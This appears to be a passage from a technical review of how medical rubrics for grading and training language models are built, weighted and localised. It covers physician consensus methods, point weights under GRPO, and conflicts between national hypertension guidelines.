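The Japanese reviewers flagged 67 items. About a third of the problems came from the original criteria, and those problems affected roughly 2% of the criteria the reviewers read. The true share may be higher, because the specialists had already corrected some errors, and the 79 cases weren't a random sample of HealthBench.

Catching or preventing most of these errors doesn't require a panel. Any attentive reader can spot an unfinished sentence, and a writing rule can prevent duplicates. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, for instance, did not allow its clinicians to score the same medical claim twice within one question.

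### How panels reach a decision

Medicine has three established procedures for disputes that better wording can't settle. Guideline developers often use them where trials give no clear answer.

In the Delphi method, the organizers send each expert a list of statements, and the experts rate them and explain their ratings anonymously. The organizers then return a summary of the ratings and comments, and the experts rate the statements again. This continues until the ratings meet a threshold or the planned rounds run out. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others, and physicians in distant countries can take part because the experts never need to meet.

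*Delphi studies in social and health sciences* describes a Delphi on how researchers should report Delphi studies. The organizers invited 1,072 experts to judge a draft checklist of 65 items, and 91 completed the first round. From the second round on, the experts saw each item's average rating and spread, a summary of the comments, and their own previous answer. After three rounds, an item stayed if at least 75% of respondents had rated it 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. Because so few of the invited experts completed the first round, the result mainly reflects the views of people willing to spend time on the subject.

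Consensus procedures have different stopping rules. In *Workplace Strategies to Reduce Burnout in Veterinary Nurses and Technicians*, at least 75% of the panel had to endorse a strategy in two consecutive ratings. The panel reached that threshold within two rounds, so the organizers cancelled the remaining rounds.

The nominal group technique usually takes a single meeting of around five to twelve people. A moderator poses a question, such as what a good answer to this patient must contain, and everyone writes down ideas in silence. The participants then take turns reading out one idea at a time until all are listed. They clarify the ideas through discussion, combine duplicates, and privately rate or rank the results. The moderator adds up the votes, which normally ends the process. The participants know who proposed what, so only the vote is anonymous. The silent writing suits rubric work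 because each physician lists criteria before seeing anyone else's, which avoids the anchoring that affects reviewers of a finished draft.

The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method starts with a literature review and a detailed list of indications. The organizers typically recruit nine panelists from several specialties. Each panelist rates every indication alone, from 1 to 9. The panelists then meet, and each sees their own ratings beside the anonymous distribution of the group's ratings. After discussing the differences, they rate everything again in private. The process ends there, whether or not they agree.

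An indication counts as appropriate if the median, or middle, rating is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. Under the usual rule for nine panelists, an indication also counts as uncertain if at least three rate it 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. For a rubric, the panelists would rate each criterion from 1 (certainly doesn't belong) to 9 (certainly belongs).

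### One criterion, nine ratings

Suppose nine physicians rate the criterion "recommends specialist review within two weeks" and give it 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7, and seven of the nine ratings (78%) are at least 7. A rule that requires a median of at least 7 would include the criterion in the rubric, but a rule that requires at least 80% of ratings to be 7 or higher would exclude it.

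| Rule for keeping a criterion | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| RAND/UCLA: a median of at least 7, without disagreement | 7 | Keep |
| At least 75% rate it 7 or above | 78% | Keep |
| At least 80% rate it 7 or above | 78% | Drop |
| At least 75% give it one of the top two ratings | 44% | Drop |

The last rule applies the threshold from the Delphi on reporting to a nine-point scale.

Another option is to have panelists label each criterion essential or not essential. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, use a formula for such votes that Lawshe published in 1975:

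content validity ratio = (essential votes − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

The ratio is 1 if everyone considers the criterion essential, 0 if half do and −1 if nobody does. If only the seven physicians who gave at least a 7 voted "essential", the ratio would be (7 − 4.5) ÷ 4.5, or 0.56. The developer would still need a cut-off to decide whether 0.56 is enough.

If the criterion stays and gets a weight of +5, the two physicians' dissent has no effect on the reward. Suppose a model writes several answers that differ only in whether they recommend the two-week review. GRPO gives the answers without it the same negative advantage as it would if all nine physicians had approved the criterion.

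Adjusting the weight to reflect the vote wouldn't help in this case. If seven physicians would give the criterion +5 and two would give it −5, the average weight is about +2.8. But as in the scan example, a smaller weight changes the advantages only when the answers also differ on other criteria.

The two dissenters might be the only panelists from rural clinics, where the nearest specialist is hours away. Their low ratings did not change the RAND/UCLA result. If one of the panelists who gave a 7 had given a 3 instead, there would have been three ratings at the bottom and six at the top, and the result would have changed to uncertain. A developer who keeps only "appropriate" criteria would then have dropped the criterion.

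A yes-or-no rubric has no obvious way to include an uncertain criterion. The developer can leave it out, so that the model is not trained toward either option, or replace it with one that rewards explaining both.

### Would another panel decide the same way?

The choice of members can matter a great deal, as it did for the two British panels on gallbladder surgery. But two panels drawn from the same group of physicians can also disagree by chance alone.

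Suppose 80% of all physicians would give a criterion at least a 7 and the rest would give it a 3 or less. A developer draws nine of them at random. Under the 80% rule, at least eight must approve the criterion, because seven of nine is only 78%. The chance of that is 44%. The table gives this chance for other levels of support, along with the chance that two such panels reach the same decision. It leaves out any effect of discussion.

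| Support among all physicians | Kept, RAND/UCLA | Kept, 80% rule | Two panels agree, RAND/UCLA | Two panels agree, 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 93% | 98% | 87% |
| 80% | 74% | 44% | 61% | 51% |
| 60% | 23% | 7% | 64% | 87% |

When 80% of experts support a criterion, whether it passes the stricter rule is little more predictable than a coin toss. A high threshold keeps out more contested criteria, but it doesn't necessarily make the result more reproducible. Discussion could make two panels' decisions more alike if they consider the same evidence, or less alike if each has a different persuasive member.

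Published Delphi studies also differ in what they call consensus. *A Delphi-method-based consensus guideline for definition of treatment-resistant depression for clinical trials* states its thresholds openly, counting 95% agreement or more as strong consensus, 61 to 94% as moderate and 51 to 60% as weak. On a panel of nine, a five-to-four vote would count as weak consensus.

*Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology* reviews 86 Delphi studies on ear, nose and throat medicine. Most defined consensus, but many didn't report how they chose the panel, whether it was anonymous, what feedback it received or when the process would stop. The reviewers rated the reliability of only nine studies as good. The problem extends beyond this specialty. *Existing guidance on reporting of consensus methodology* covers 18 publications, most of which found that researchers could report consensus methods better. Schifano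 and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, note that researchers have seldom systematically documented how these studies work in practice.

These details can change the result. If the two dissenters in the nine-person example drop out after the first round and the others repeat their ratings, support rises from 78% to 100% without anyone changing their mind. An organizer who sets the threshold after seeing the votes can keep the criterion by choosing 75% or drop it by choosing 80%. For this reason, the checklist that *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics* follows has organizers define consensus in advance, including what will happen to items that don't reach it.

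### What consensus costs

One objection is that consensus produces vague criteria. Physicians may all agree that an answer should be suitably cautious while meaning different things by it. HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria have to fit thousands of conversations, so they can't specify details such as a dose of clotting factor. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* reports that three language models, which agreed only moderately with one another, classified most of the requirements in these criteria as normative rather than factual or procedural. Graders disagreed slightly more on criteria with more normative language, although wording and length together explained only about 1% of the variation. Still, graders often disagreed on these criteria even though physicians had agreed to include them.

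A consensus procedure can avoid bland statements. Physicians can judge hundreds of specific ones, as the panel on aortic aneurysm surgery did, if someone writes them and pays for the physicians' time.

Experts' time is expensive. Hisada and colleagues budgeted an hour per case (30 minutes for the specialist and 15 for each of two reviewers) and paid the physicians about 11,000 yen for it. If nine panelists spent one minute on each criterion in each of two rounds, a rubric with 13 criteria would take almost four hours of their combined time. At the same rate, HealthBench's 48,562 criteria would take about 14,600 hours.

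Sending the panel only the criteria that reviewers flag would take less time. If reviewers flagged 6.4% of criteria, as the Japanese reviewers did, HealthBench would need about 930 panel hours, plus the reviewers' own time. But the two Japanese reviewers almost never flagged the same criterion, so the panel would miss disputes that a different pair would have raised.

The loss of minority standards is a more serious objection, because the minority may be right. It may include the only panelist who has read a new trial, or the only one who treats patients like the person asking. *GAPS* (2025), which generates rubrics automatically from guidelines, criticizes HealthBench because its human authors gave no transparent reason for prioritizing one element over another. A consensus label doesn't provide that reason either. Publishing the ratings and the dissenters' comments would at least show which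 criteria were contested. A developer could then retrain the model without those criteria to see what changes.

Single-author rubrics don't reliably protect minority views either. Suppose two in nine physicians oppose early specialist review, and a developer assigns each conversation to one physician at random. About 22% of the rubrics on such questions would penalize recommending early review, and the rest would reward it. The model would receive conflicting rewards for similar patients, depending on who wrote each rubric. It would probably still learn to follow the majority, with some inconsistency. A panel also adopts the majority's view, but does so openly and applies it to every case.

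### Agreement among models

Zhu and colleagues use "consensus" differently in ConRub-Med, to mean agreement among language models. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each independently write 20 to 30 criteria for a question. A fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removes criteria with errors and groups those with the same meaning. A criterion is kept only if all three models wrote some version of it. Each rubric contains at most ten of these criteria, plus two general ones on factual correctness and appropriateness, all weighted equally.

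This is stricter than a vote, since a criterion that only one model generated is dropped even if the other two would have approved it. The same rule would have reduced the two physicians' lists of 12 and 10 criteria in the earlier example to the five they shared. It also favours obvious criteria. If three authors each have an independent 90% chance of thinking of a criterion, all three will write it 73% of the time. At 50%, this falls to 12.5%. The long lists of candidates partly make up for this.

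Zhu and colleagues did one training run with the consensus rubrics and one with each model's separate rubrics. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

| Rubric source | HealthBench Hard | DiagnosisArena | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 6.3 | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 26.0 | 41.0 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.6 | 45.0 | 82.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.0 | 37.5 | 80.6 |
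| Consensus of all three | 32.7 | 43.8 | 45.3 |

The model scored much higher on HealthBench Hard with the consensus rubrics, but its ability to follow instructions fell sharply. The full method, which also penalizes wrong content and breaks ties between answers, raised the scores to 39.0 on HealthBench Hard and 74.7 on IFEval. DeepSeek also reviewed the consensus rubrics, so some of the gain may come from removing errors rather than from requiring agreement.

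Two medical experts who didn't know where the criteria came from rated the ones from the full process as more clinically relevant than the ones from a single model. Their ratings again measure acceptance rather than overlap.

Requiring three models to agree can remove a mistake that only one of them makes, but not a mistake that all three learned from similar text. If most of their training text about back pain came from American hospitals, all three could agree on an American standard. Physicians can share a bias too, but a developer can recruit a doctor from a rural area or another country to challenge it. Adding a fourth model trained on much the same text would be less likely to expose a shared bias.

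## What do point weights say about priorities?

After a panel agrees on a rubric's criteria, it must decide how many points each is worth. These weights are its only way to teach the model which advice to keep when an answer can't include everything.

### Who sets the points

HealthBench's physicians could give a criterion from −10 to +10 points, and MedRealMM's scale runs from −20 to +20. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026), clinicians chose weights from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). A longer scale allows finer distinctions, though a physician may have no particular reason for choosing 7 over 6.

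Other developers use categories. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset, a language model gave every criterion both a number and a label. The researchers trained on the labels, which they converted into weights themselves.

| Label | Weight | Share of criteria | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 | 31% | 42% |
| Important | 0.7 | 34% | 33% |
| Optional | 0.3 | 22% | 9% |
| Pitfall | 0.9 | 13% | 16% |

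The conversion changed some priorities, and no clinician chose the 0.7 and 0.9 weights it assigned in the bicarbonate example. The model had given 4 points for explaining the partial dose and 3 for showing the calculation, but both criteria were "important", so both became 0.7. The pitfall had the smallest number on the rubric, −1, but its weight became 0.9, almost as much as an essential criterion.

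ClinConsensus and ConRub-Med weight all criteria equally. Their rubrics can still favor some topics over others, but only through the number of criteria on each. An author who thinks emergency advice matters most, for example, would have to write several criteria about it.

Reviewers can't always influence the weights. In one project, a second clinician checked the weights and wording and looked for missing criteria. Ismail and colleagues, who ran the project, say this turns one expert's opinion into "specialty consensus", which is a strong claim to base on one colleague's approval. The Japanese physicians who adapted HealthBench could also change points, and the clinicians who reviewed the CLR-voyance rubrics could reorder criteria by importance. When all criteria have equal weights, a reviewer who thinks one counts for too much can only delete it or combine it with another.

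### One large criterion against many small ones

Suppose a rubric has a safety criterion, such as telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, worth 10 points, and also lists five useful details. One answer meets only the safety criterion, and another includes all five details but misses it.

| | Details worth 3 each | Details worth 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Safety criterion only | 10/25 = 0.40 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
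| Five details only | 15/25 = 0.60 | 5/15 = 0.33 |

An author who gives the ambulance 10 points and each detail 3 has probably tried to put safety first, but the answer without the ambulance still scores higher. Even at one point each, eleven details would outweigh the ambulance, so the number of minor criteria also acts as a weight. That number depends partly on writing style, because one author may write a single criterion, "describes how to take the medicine", where another writes four on dose, timing, food and missed tablets.

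Some developers also treat the number of criteria as meaningful. One design principle in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) is that a reward should account for how many criteria a question has, since questions with more criteria are typically harder. But a question may also have more criteria just because its author prefers to write short ones.

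A rubric author can keep smaller details from outweighing the safety criterion by adding a penalty of −10 for omitting it. The answer that includes five 3-point details but omits the safety criterion then scores 5/25, or 0.20, which is lower than the score of the answer that meets it. The duplicate criteria in HealthBench's haemophilia rubric have the same effect.

### What is left of a weight after training

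GRPO removes much of the information in a weight. In the scan example, weights of +6 and +1 produced the same advantages, as they would in any group whose answers differ on only one criterion. If that criterion has weight w on a rubric with W positive points, meeting it changes the score by w/W. Every answer's distance from the group's mean is then proportional to w/W, and so is the standard deviation. Dividing one by the other cancels the size of the weight and leaves its sign:

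advantage = ± (m − p) ÷ √(p(1 − p))

Here m is 1 for an answer that meets the criterion and 0 for one that doesn't, and p is the share of the group that meets it. If three of eight answers meet a positive criterion, those three get +1.29 and the other five get −0.77, whether the criterion is worth 1 point or 10.

The same thing happens across questions. If half the answers to one question mention an ambulance, worth 10 points, and half the answers to another use a bulleted list, worth 1 point, both groups produce advantages of +1 and −1. Training then pushes the model towards using bulleted lists as strongly as towards mentioning an ambulance.

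Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) criticize this loss of information in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA. In their example with two answers, a gap of one point and a gap of two points both give advantages of about ±0.71. Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation, which gives ±0.5 and ±1.0 instead, so the size of a weight matters again. When Liu and colleagues tried this while training a small model to use software tools, the model learned to choose the right tools but not to follow the required format.

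Weights still matter when criteria favour different answers. The next table adds two answers to the ambulance example, so the group contains every combination.

| Answer | Advantage, details worth 3 | Advantage, details worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance and details | +1.39 | +1.34 |
| Ambulance only | −0.28 | +0.45 |
| Details only | +0.28 | −0.45 |
| Neither | −1.39 | −1.34 |

The change in weights barely affects the best and worst answers, and only the two in the middle change sign. A model with room to mention both the ambulance and the details would learn to do so under either set of weights, so the weights should matter most when a length limit or a penalty for rambling forces a choice.

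Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that 52% to 81% of criteria, depending on the model and dataset, got the same verdict for every answer in a group. If no answer in a group mentions the ambulance, the model learns nothing from the 10 points assigned to it.

Developers sometimes adjust the experts' weights during training for this reason. *RuACT* (2026) tests a version of a method called POW3R, which multiplies each weight by 1 + 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that meet the criterion. The multiplier is 1 when all or none of the answers meet it and rises to 1.5 when half do. Suppose one answer in eight mentions the ambulance and half mention each detail. The ambulance's weight rises from 10 to 12.2, while the combined weight of the five details rises from 15 to 22.5. The adjustment favours criteria that about half the answers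 meet, which aren't necessarily the ones the physician cared about most.

Liu and colleagues report that when one goal is much easier than another, models often optimize for the easy one whatever the weights. They recommend giving credit for the easy goal only if the answer reaches a set standard on the hard one. In the ambulance example, the details would earn no points unless the answer also mentioned the ambulance. Their experiments covered tool use, mathematics and programming, but medical rubrics also combine easy goals, such as a polite tone, with hard ones, such as a correct diagnosis.

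All this may help explain why Gunjal and colleagues' model scored lower on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations when the training rubrics had importance labels (37.2%) than when they didn't (38.8%). The labels came from a language model, so physicians' weights might have helped more.

### Do models get the important things wrong?

Ismail and colleagues argue that current models invert clinical priorities. Clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios in anaesthesia, internal and family medicine, emergency medicine and obstetrics. They also wrote an ideal answer to each scenario and broke it down into 25 to 62 criteria. Experts then judged answers from GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against all 184 criteria.

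| Weight | Criteria | Criteria met, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80.0–90.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3–45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8–38.1% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32.4–41.7% |

All three models missed 55 of the 108 critical criteria, which is worrying when the case is a ruptured aneurysm or a cardiac arrest on the operating table. But the table shows about level performance from weight 3 to weight 5, so the "inversion", in which performance falls as importance rises, depends on the ten trivial criteria and the single criterion with weight 2.

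The critical criteria were probably harder as well as more important. One required the model to notice that a falling blood marker contradicted the admission diagnosis of heart failure. Another required it to connect three drugs to kidney damage, and the kidney damage to a build-up of aspirin-like drugs in the blood. The models met all five style criteria and seven of the eight instruction-following criteria, which don't require this kind of reasoning. A doctor might also find it easier to format a table than to spot a drug interaction, without thinking the table matters more.

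The choice of scenarios also lowered the scores. The project kept a scenario only if the three models averaged below 0.60. Because critical criteria carry 70% of all the points, a scenario on which the models met most of the critical criteria would have had little chance of being kept.

One scenario with a particularly large effect concerned a woman with severe asthma who was pregnant with twins and had pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. It contained 38 of the critical criteria, and all three models missed 33 of them. Without it, Claude would have met between 57% and 64% of the critical criteria, and the other two between 43% and 50%. These are ranges because the paper doesn't give each model's count for that scenario alone. The scenario's central safety criterion was to describe the blood-pressure drug labetalol as *relatively* contraindicated in asthma, meaning that its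 benefits may still outweigh its risks. The models failed this critical criterion by being too cautious and treating the drug as ruled out.

The weights made little difference to the total scores. Across all 184 criteria, Claude scores 42.7% with the weights and 45.1% with every criterion counted equally. Weighting also lowers the other two models' scores by about two points. Because 59% of the criteria are labeled critical, the label does little to distinguish them from the rest.

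To test for misplaced priorities, a researcher could limit each answer to five recommendations and see which ones the model keeps. If the model can explain the labetalol problem when asked directly, but uses its recommendations on minor matters, its priorities are at fault. If it can't explain the problem at all, the criterion was too hard. Answers from clinicians who hadn't seen the rubrics would also help, since clinicians might do best on the trivial criteria too.

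### Changing the weights with the task

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, interpret the same results as clinical confirmation that models make dangerous omissions. This interpretation relies too heavily on a comparison with few trivial criteria, but their recommendation doesn't depend on it. They recommend capping the score when a response misses a safety-critical point, so that no number of other details can make up for the omission.

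*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) proposes that raters score an answer from 1 to 5 in up to seven areas. It suggests weighting the areas differently for diagnosis, long patient records and communication with patients.

| Area | Diagnosis | Records | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Reasoning process | 25% | 20% | 15% |
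| Diagnostic reasoning | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| Order and timing of events | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Safety | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Communication | 5% | 5% | 15% |

The paper calls these profiles illustrative, and nobody has validated them. It recommends that researchers choose a profile before seeing any results, since otherwise they could pick the one that makes their model look best.

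An answer that scored 1 for safety and a perfect 5 in every other area would average 4.6 under the diagnosis profile, 4.8 under the records profile and 4.0 under the communication profile, which gives safety the most weight. Because a dangerous answer could still score this high, the proposal adds a separate flag for safety-critical errors. Case authors define these errors in advance, and a high average can't cancel the flag.

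A cap would work less well as a reward than as a warning on a score sheet. If every answer in a GRPO group misses the safety point and the cap gives them all the same score, the model learns nothing from that question, even if some answers had better details than others. Someone would also have to decide which criteria deserve a cap, because if all 108 critical criteria in Ismail and colleagues' rubrics had one, almost every answer would be capped.

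### Dropping the points altogether

Yazdani and colleagues take a different approach, which they call Rubric Response Theory. It borrows from item response theory, a branch of exam statistics that estimates a student's ability from which questions they got right, taking into account how hard each question was. Here the answer takes the place of the student and the criteria take the place of the questions. The chance that an answer of quality z meets a criterion is

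P = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, b is the criterion's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. An answer whose quality equals b has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. A small network predicts a and b from the question and the criterion's wording, and keeps updating its predictions during training. The reward is the value of z that best explains which criteria the answer met and missed, starting from the assumption that most answers are near average.

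Training the small model Qwen3.5-4B with a new reward that ignored the rubrics' point weights raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over ordinary GRPO, averaged over four datasets. The gain was also 1.7 when the researchers scored the answers using those weights. On two other small models, the differences in the share of criteria met were −0.2 and +0.1. Each condition had only one training run, so the 1.7 gain could be partly luck.

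The method does not measure clinical importance. Suppose the ambulance criterion is hard (b = 1.5), the five details are easy (b = −1), every criterion has a discrimination of 1, and quality has a standard normal distribution before any criteria are marked. The answer that meets only the ambulance criterion gets an estimated quality of about −1.0, and the answer that meets only the five details gets about +0.5. Both estimates would be the same whether the physician gave the ambulance criterion 10 points or 1,000.

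The method also assumes that a rubric measures one shared quality, and that a better answer is more likely to meet each criterion. A rubric that rewards both thoroughness and brevity breaks this assumption, because the same change can help with one and hurt the other. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that allowing for several separate qualities could accommodate such trade-offs. The method does not fully solve the problem of split criteria either. It treats verdicts as independent given an answer's quality, but criteria with similar wording still overlapped more than this assumption allows.

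### Asking experts what they would trade

Health researchers can set weights using methods that leave a record of how people chose them. In **swing weighting**, participants imagine an option that scores worst on every criterion and decide which criterion they would first raise from worst to best. They give that improvement 100 points and rate the others against it. The organizers then divide each rating by the total to get the weights.

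In a rubric, each improvement would be a change from missing a criterion to meeting it. A physician might give the ambulance 100 points and each of the five details 10. The ambulance's weight is then 100/150, or 67%, as in the version with one-point details. The organizer could then ask the physician what all five details are worth together. If she says 30 rather than 50, the details overlap, and the rubric should give them 6 each. Asking about whole groups first, then dividing each group's points among its criteria, stops an author from giving a topic more weight by splitting it into more criteria.

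A **discrete choice experiment** doesn't ask for numbers. Participants see pairs of imaginary options that differ in several ways and choose one from each pair. A common statistical model assumes that each option has a value V, the sum of the weights of its features, and that

chance of choosing A = e^V(A) ÷ (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

If 75% of physicians prefer the ambulance-only answer to the details-only answer, the values of the two answers differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. Researchers can work out the weight of each detail from choices between other combinations. They can also use these choices to look for groups that choose differently, such as a minority of physicians who consistently prefer the details, which an average weight would hide.

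The ClinAlign physicians chose between pairs of answers, but the answers differed in many ways at once, so it would be hard to tell which difference decided a choice. An experiment to measure their priorities would need answers written to differ on chosen criteria but match in length and tone.

Doing this for every rubric would be far too slow. A rubric with 11 criteria, the median in HealthBench, has 2,048 possible combinations of met and unmet criteria. Even if 50 physicians each compared only 15 carefully selected pairs, at two minutes a pair, they would spend a combined 25 hours on one rubric, or 125,000 hours on 5,000 conversations. A developer could instead elicit weights for types of criteria, such as emergency advice, drug doses and tone, and apply them across many rubrics. That would lose some detail, since a wrong dose of paracetamol and a wrong dose of insulin aren't equally dangerous.

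The developer could also ask physicians only about weights that affect training. To find them, it would score groups of the model's own answers with the existing weights, then again with each weight halved and doubled, and note where an answer's advantage changes sign. In the four-answer example, doubling the ambulance criterion from 10 to 20 when details are worth 3 each reverses the two middle answers, so the developer would ask physicians about that trade-off. If no plausible change to a weight reverses any answers, it hardly matters whether the author set it at 6 or 7.

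## What happens when national guidelines conflict?

Even after a developer settles how much each rubric criterion counts, a criterion that should add points in one country may need to subtract them in another. National guidelines differ, so a physician who follows her own country's may penalize advice that a colleague abroad is supposed to give. Hypertension, or persistently high blood pressure, is a good example. It affects about 1.3 billion adults, and American, European and Japanese medical societies have all issued new guidelines on it since 2023.

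### One reading, three names

A blood pressure reading gives the pressure in the arteries when the heart beats (systolic) and between beats (diastolic), in millimetres of mercury. Suppose an otherwise healthy 50-year-old has a reading of 134/86.

| Guideline | Name for 134/86 | Systolic target during treatment |
|---|---|---|
| American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology, 2025 | Stage 1 hypertension | Below 130, with encouragement to get below 120 |
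| European Society of Cardiology, 2024 | Elevated blood pressure | 120–129 |
| European Society of Hypertension, 2023 | High-normal blood pressure | Below 130, without actively aiming below 120 |
| Japanese Society of Hypertension | Elevated blood pressure | Below 130 |

The American blood pressure categories have not changed since 2017 and are listed in the American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025). *A commentary from the European Renal Best Practice* (Kanbay, Copur and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the European categories. *Prognostic impact of the timing of antihypertensive medication initiation for hypertension* gives the Japanese category, and *Key highlights of the Japanese Society of Hypertension Guidelines* (2025) gives the Japanese target.

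Guidelines can also define the same term differently. "Elevated" blood pressure means a systolic reading of 120 to 129 in the American guideline and 130 to 139 in the Japanese one. In the European Society of Cardiology's guideline, the range is 120 to 139, according to *How the Latest Guidelines Are Changing the Diagnostic and Therapeutic Landscape*. A criterion that rewards calling a systolic reading of 125 "elevated" would therefore be correct under the American guideline but incorrect under the Japanese one.

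*The 2025 AHA/ACC hypertension guidelines* estimates that about 46% of American adults have hypertension with a cut-off of 130/80 and about 32% with a cut-off of 140/90. So roughly one American adult in seven has hypertension only under the lower, American cut-off.

Treatment differs less than the names do. Kanbay and colleagues find that the American and European guidelines mostly agree on who should take drugs and on a target below 130/80 for most patients. All of them recommend less salt, more exercise and weight loss where needed. Most criteria on a blood pressure rubric would therefore have the same sign whether the rubric followed American or European guidelines.

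The 50-year-old is one of the exceptions. Under the American guideline, drugs are reasonable even at low risk if three to six months of healthier habits don't bring the reading below 130/80. Under the European guidelines, the same person would continue with lifestyle changes alone. *Shifting Thresholds* makes the same comparison for Americans newly eligible for treatment, particularly older women with metabolic risk. The guidelines also define "low risk" differently. The American threshold for high risk is a 7.5% chance of cardiovascular disease within ten years, while the European Society of Cardiology's is 10%, and they use different equations to calculate that chance.

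### Where the guidelines point in opposite directions

The sharpest conflict is over how far to lower blood pressure. The American guideline encourages a systolic pressure below 120, while the European Society of Hypertension recommends not actively aiming for it. If a rubric contained the criterion "encourages the user to aim for a systolic pressure below 120", an American author could give it +4 and a European author −4, each following their own guideline. As in the scan example, these scores would train the model in opposite directions.

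Guidelines also conflict over when to treat older patients. The American guideline and the European Society of Cardiology recommend drugs at 140/90 at any age, so an 82-year-old with a reading of 150/78 qualifies. The European Society of Hypertension recommends starting them at a systolic pressure of 160 from the age of 80, so the same patient does not. A developer following "the European standard" would still have to choose between the two societies. The European Society of Cardiology also advises caution in setting targets for people who are frail or at least 85, so a careful rubric would need more than the two thresholds.

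Japan has moved towards stricter blood pressure targets for older patients. Its 2019 guideline set a target below 140/90 for people aged 75 and over without certain other conditions, according to *Blood pressure status, JSH 2019-based control rate, and associated factors*. The 2025 guideline sets a target below 130/80 for everyone, but *Ikigai in aging hearts* reports that it also has a chapter on older adults, which emphasizes whether they can tolerate the treatment. A rubric criterion that copied only the target would leave out that qualification.

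### Evidence, values and circumstances

This disagreement is partly about evidence. *The 2025 AHA/ACC hypertension guidelines* bases the 130/80 cut-off on trials such as SPRINT, which found benefits from tighter control in high-risk patients. It attributes the 140/90 cut-off to older trials and population studies, and to a wish to avoid overdiagnosis. A new trial could show how much low-risk people with a systolic reading of 134 gain from tablets.

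The same trial couldn't show whether a small gain is worth a diagnosis and years of tablets. Two committees could agree on every number and still disagree about that, because one may give more weight to early prevention and the other to freedom from treatment. *Shifting Thresholds* predicts that treatment will vary with "health-system philosophy" even among patients with the same risk.

Priorities also depend on what a country has already achieved. The Japanese medical publisher 日本医事新報社 (Nihon Iji Shinpōsha) reprints an estimate that in 2017, 43 million people in Japan had blood pressure of at least 140/90 or took drugs for hypertension, and about 31 million of them did not have their blood pressure under control. According to the accompanying text, so many patients remain just above 140/90 that Japan hasn't yet reached the American and European debate over lower readings. Lack of access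 doesn't explain the poor control, since Japan has universal health coverage and the drugs are widely available.

Other differences come from local circumstances, and no trial or debate would remove them. Countries have different emergency numbers, and a drug sold over the counter in one may need a prescription in another. Cystic fibrosis, an inherited lung disease, is so rare in Japan that few general clinicians there know how to manage its infections. Screening programmes also differ. In Japan's bowel cancer programme, people take a stool test every year and have a colonoscopy if it is positive. A rubric author from a country where healthy people go straight to colonoscopy would probably write a different criterion for the same question.

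A developer needs to treat conflicts over evidence, circumstances and values differently. If the guidelines disagree about evidence, the better-supported one may deserve the rubric's points everywhere. If circumstances differ, each country's advice is correct in that country, and applying it elsewhere is a mistake. If values differ, choosing one guideline for all users imposes one society's preferences on the rest.

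### How much of HealthBench holds in Japan?

In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) made a first estimate of how many HealthBench rubrics contain assumptions that don't fit Japan. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's language model, whether each of the 5,000 conversations and its criteria suited Japanese health care.

| Gemini's judgment | Conversations | "Rubric criteria" |
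|---|---|---|
| Directly applicable | 4,106 (82.1%) | 1,956 (39.1%) |
| Applicable with adjustments | 716 (14.3%) | 2,855 (57.1%) |
| Inapplicable | 133 (2.7%) | 189 (3.8%) |

Hisada and colleagues conclude that the topics of medical conversations are often universal, while the standards for a good answer are mostly local. In one example, a user newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes asked what to eat. A model answering in Japanese suggested tofu and natto as protein sources, but the grader marked a criterion as unmet partly because the answer didn't mention foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt.

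In a more serious case, a user with scalp psoriasis could no longer afford to visit the clinic. One criterion allowed up to ten nights of clobetasol, a very strong steroid, without a dermatologist's supervision. Gemini judged this inappropriate in Japan, where clobetasol is available only on prescription.

The 39.1% needs careful reading. The right-hand column adds up to exactly 5,000, the number of rubrics rather than of criteria, so Gemini seems to have judged each rubric as a whole. One American helpline among 11 sound criteria would be enough to put a rubric in the middle row. If each criterion had an independent 8% chance of needing a change, only 0.92¹¹, or 40%, of 11-criterion rubrics would need none. The result is therefore compatible with a small share of misplaced criteria, although the share would be higher if they cluster in particular rubrics. (The conversations add up to only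 4,955, and the paper doesn't account for the other 45.)

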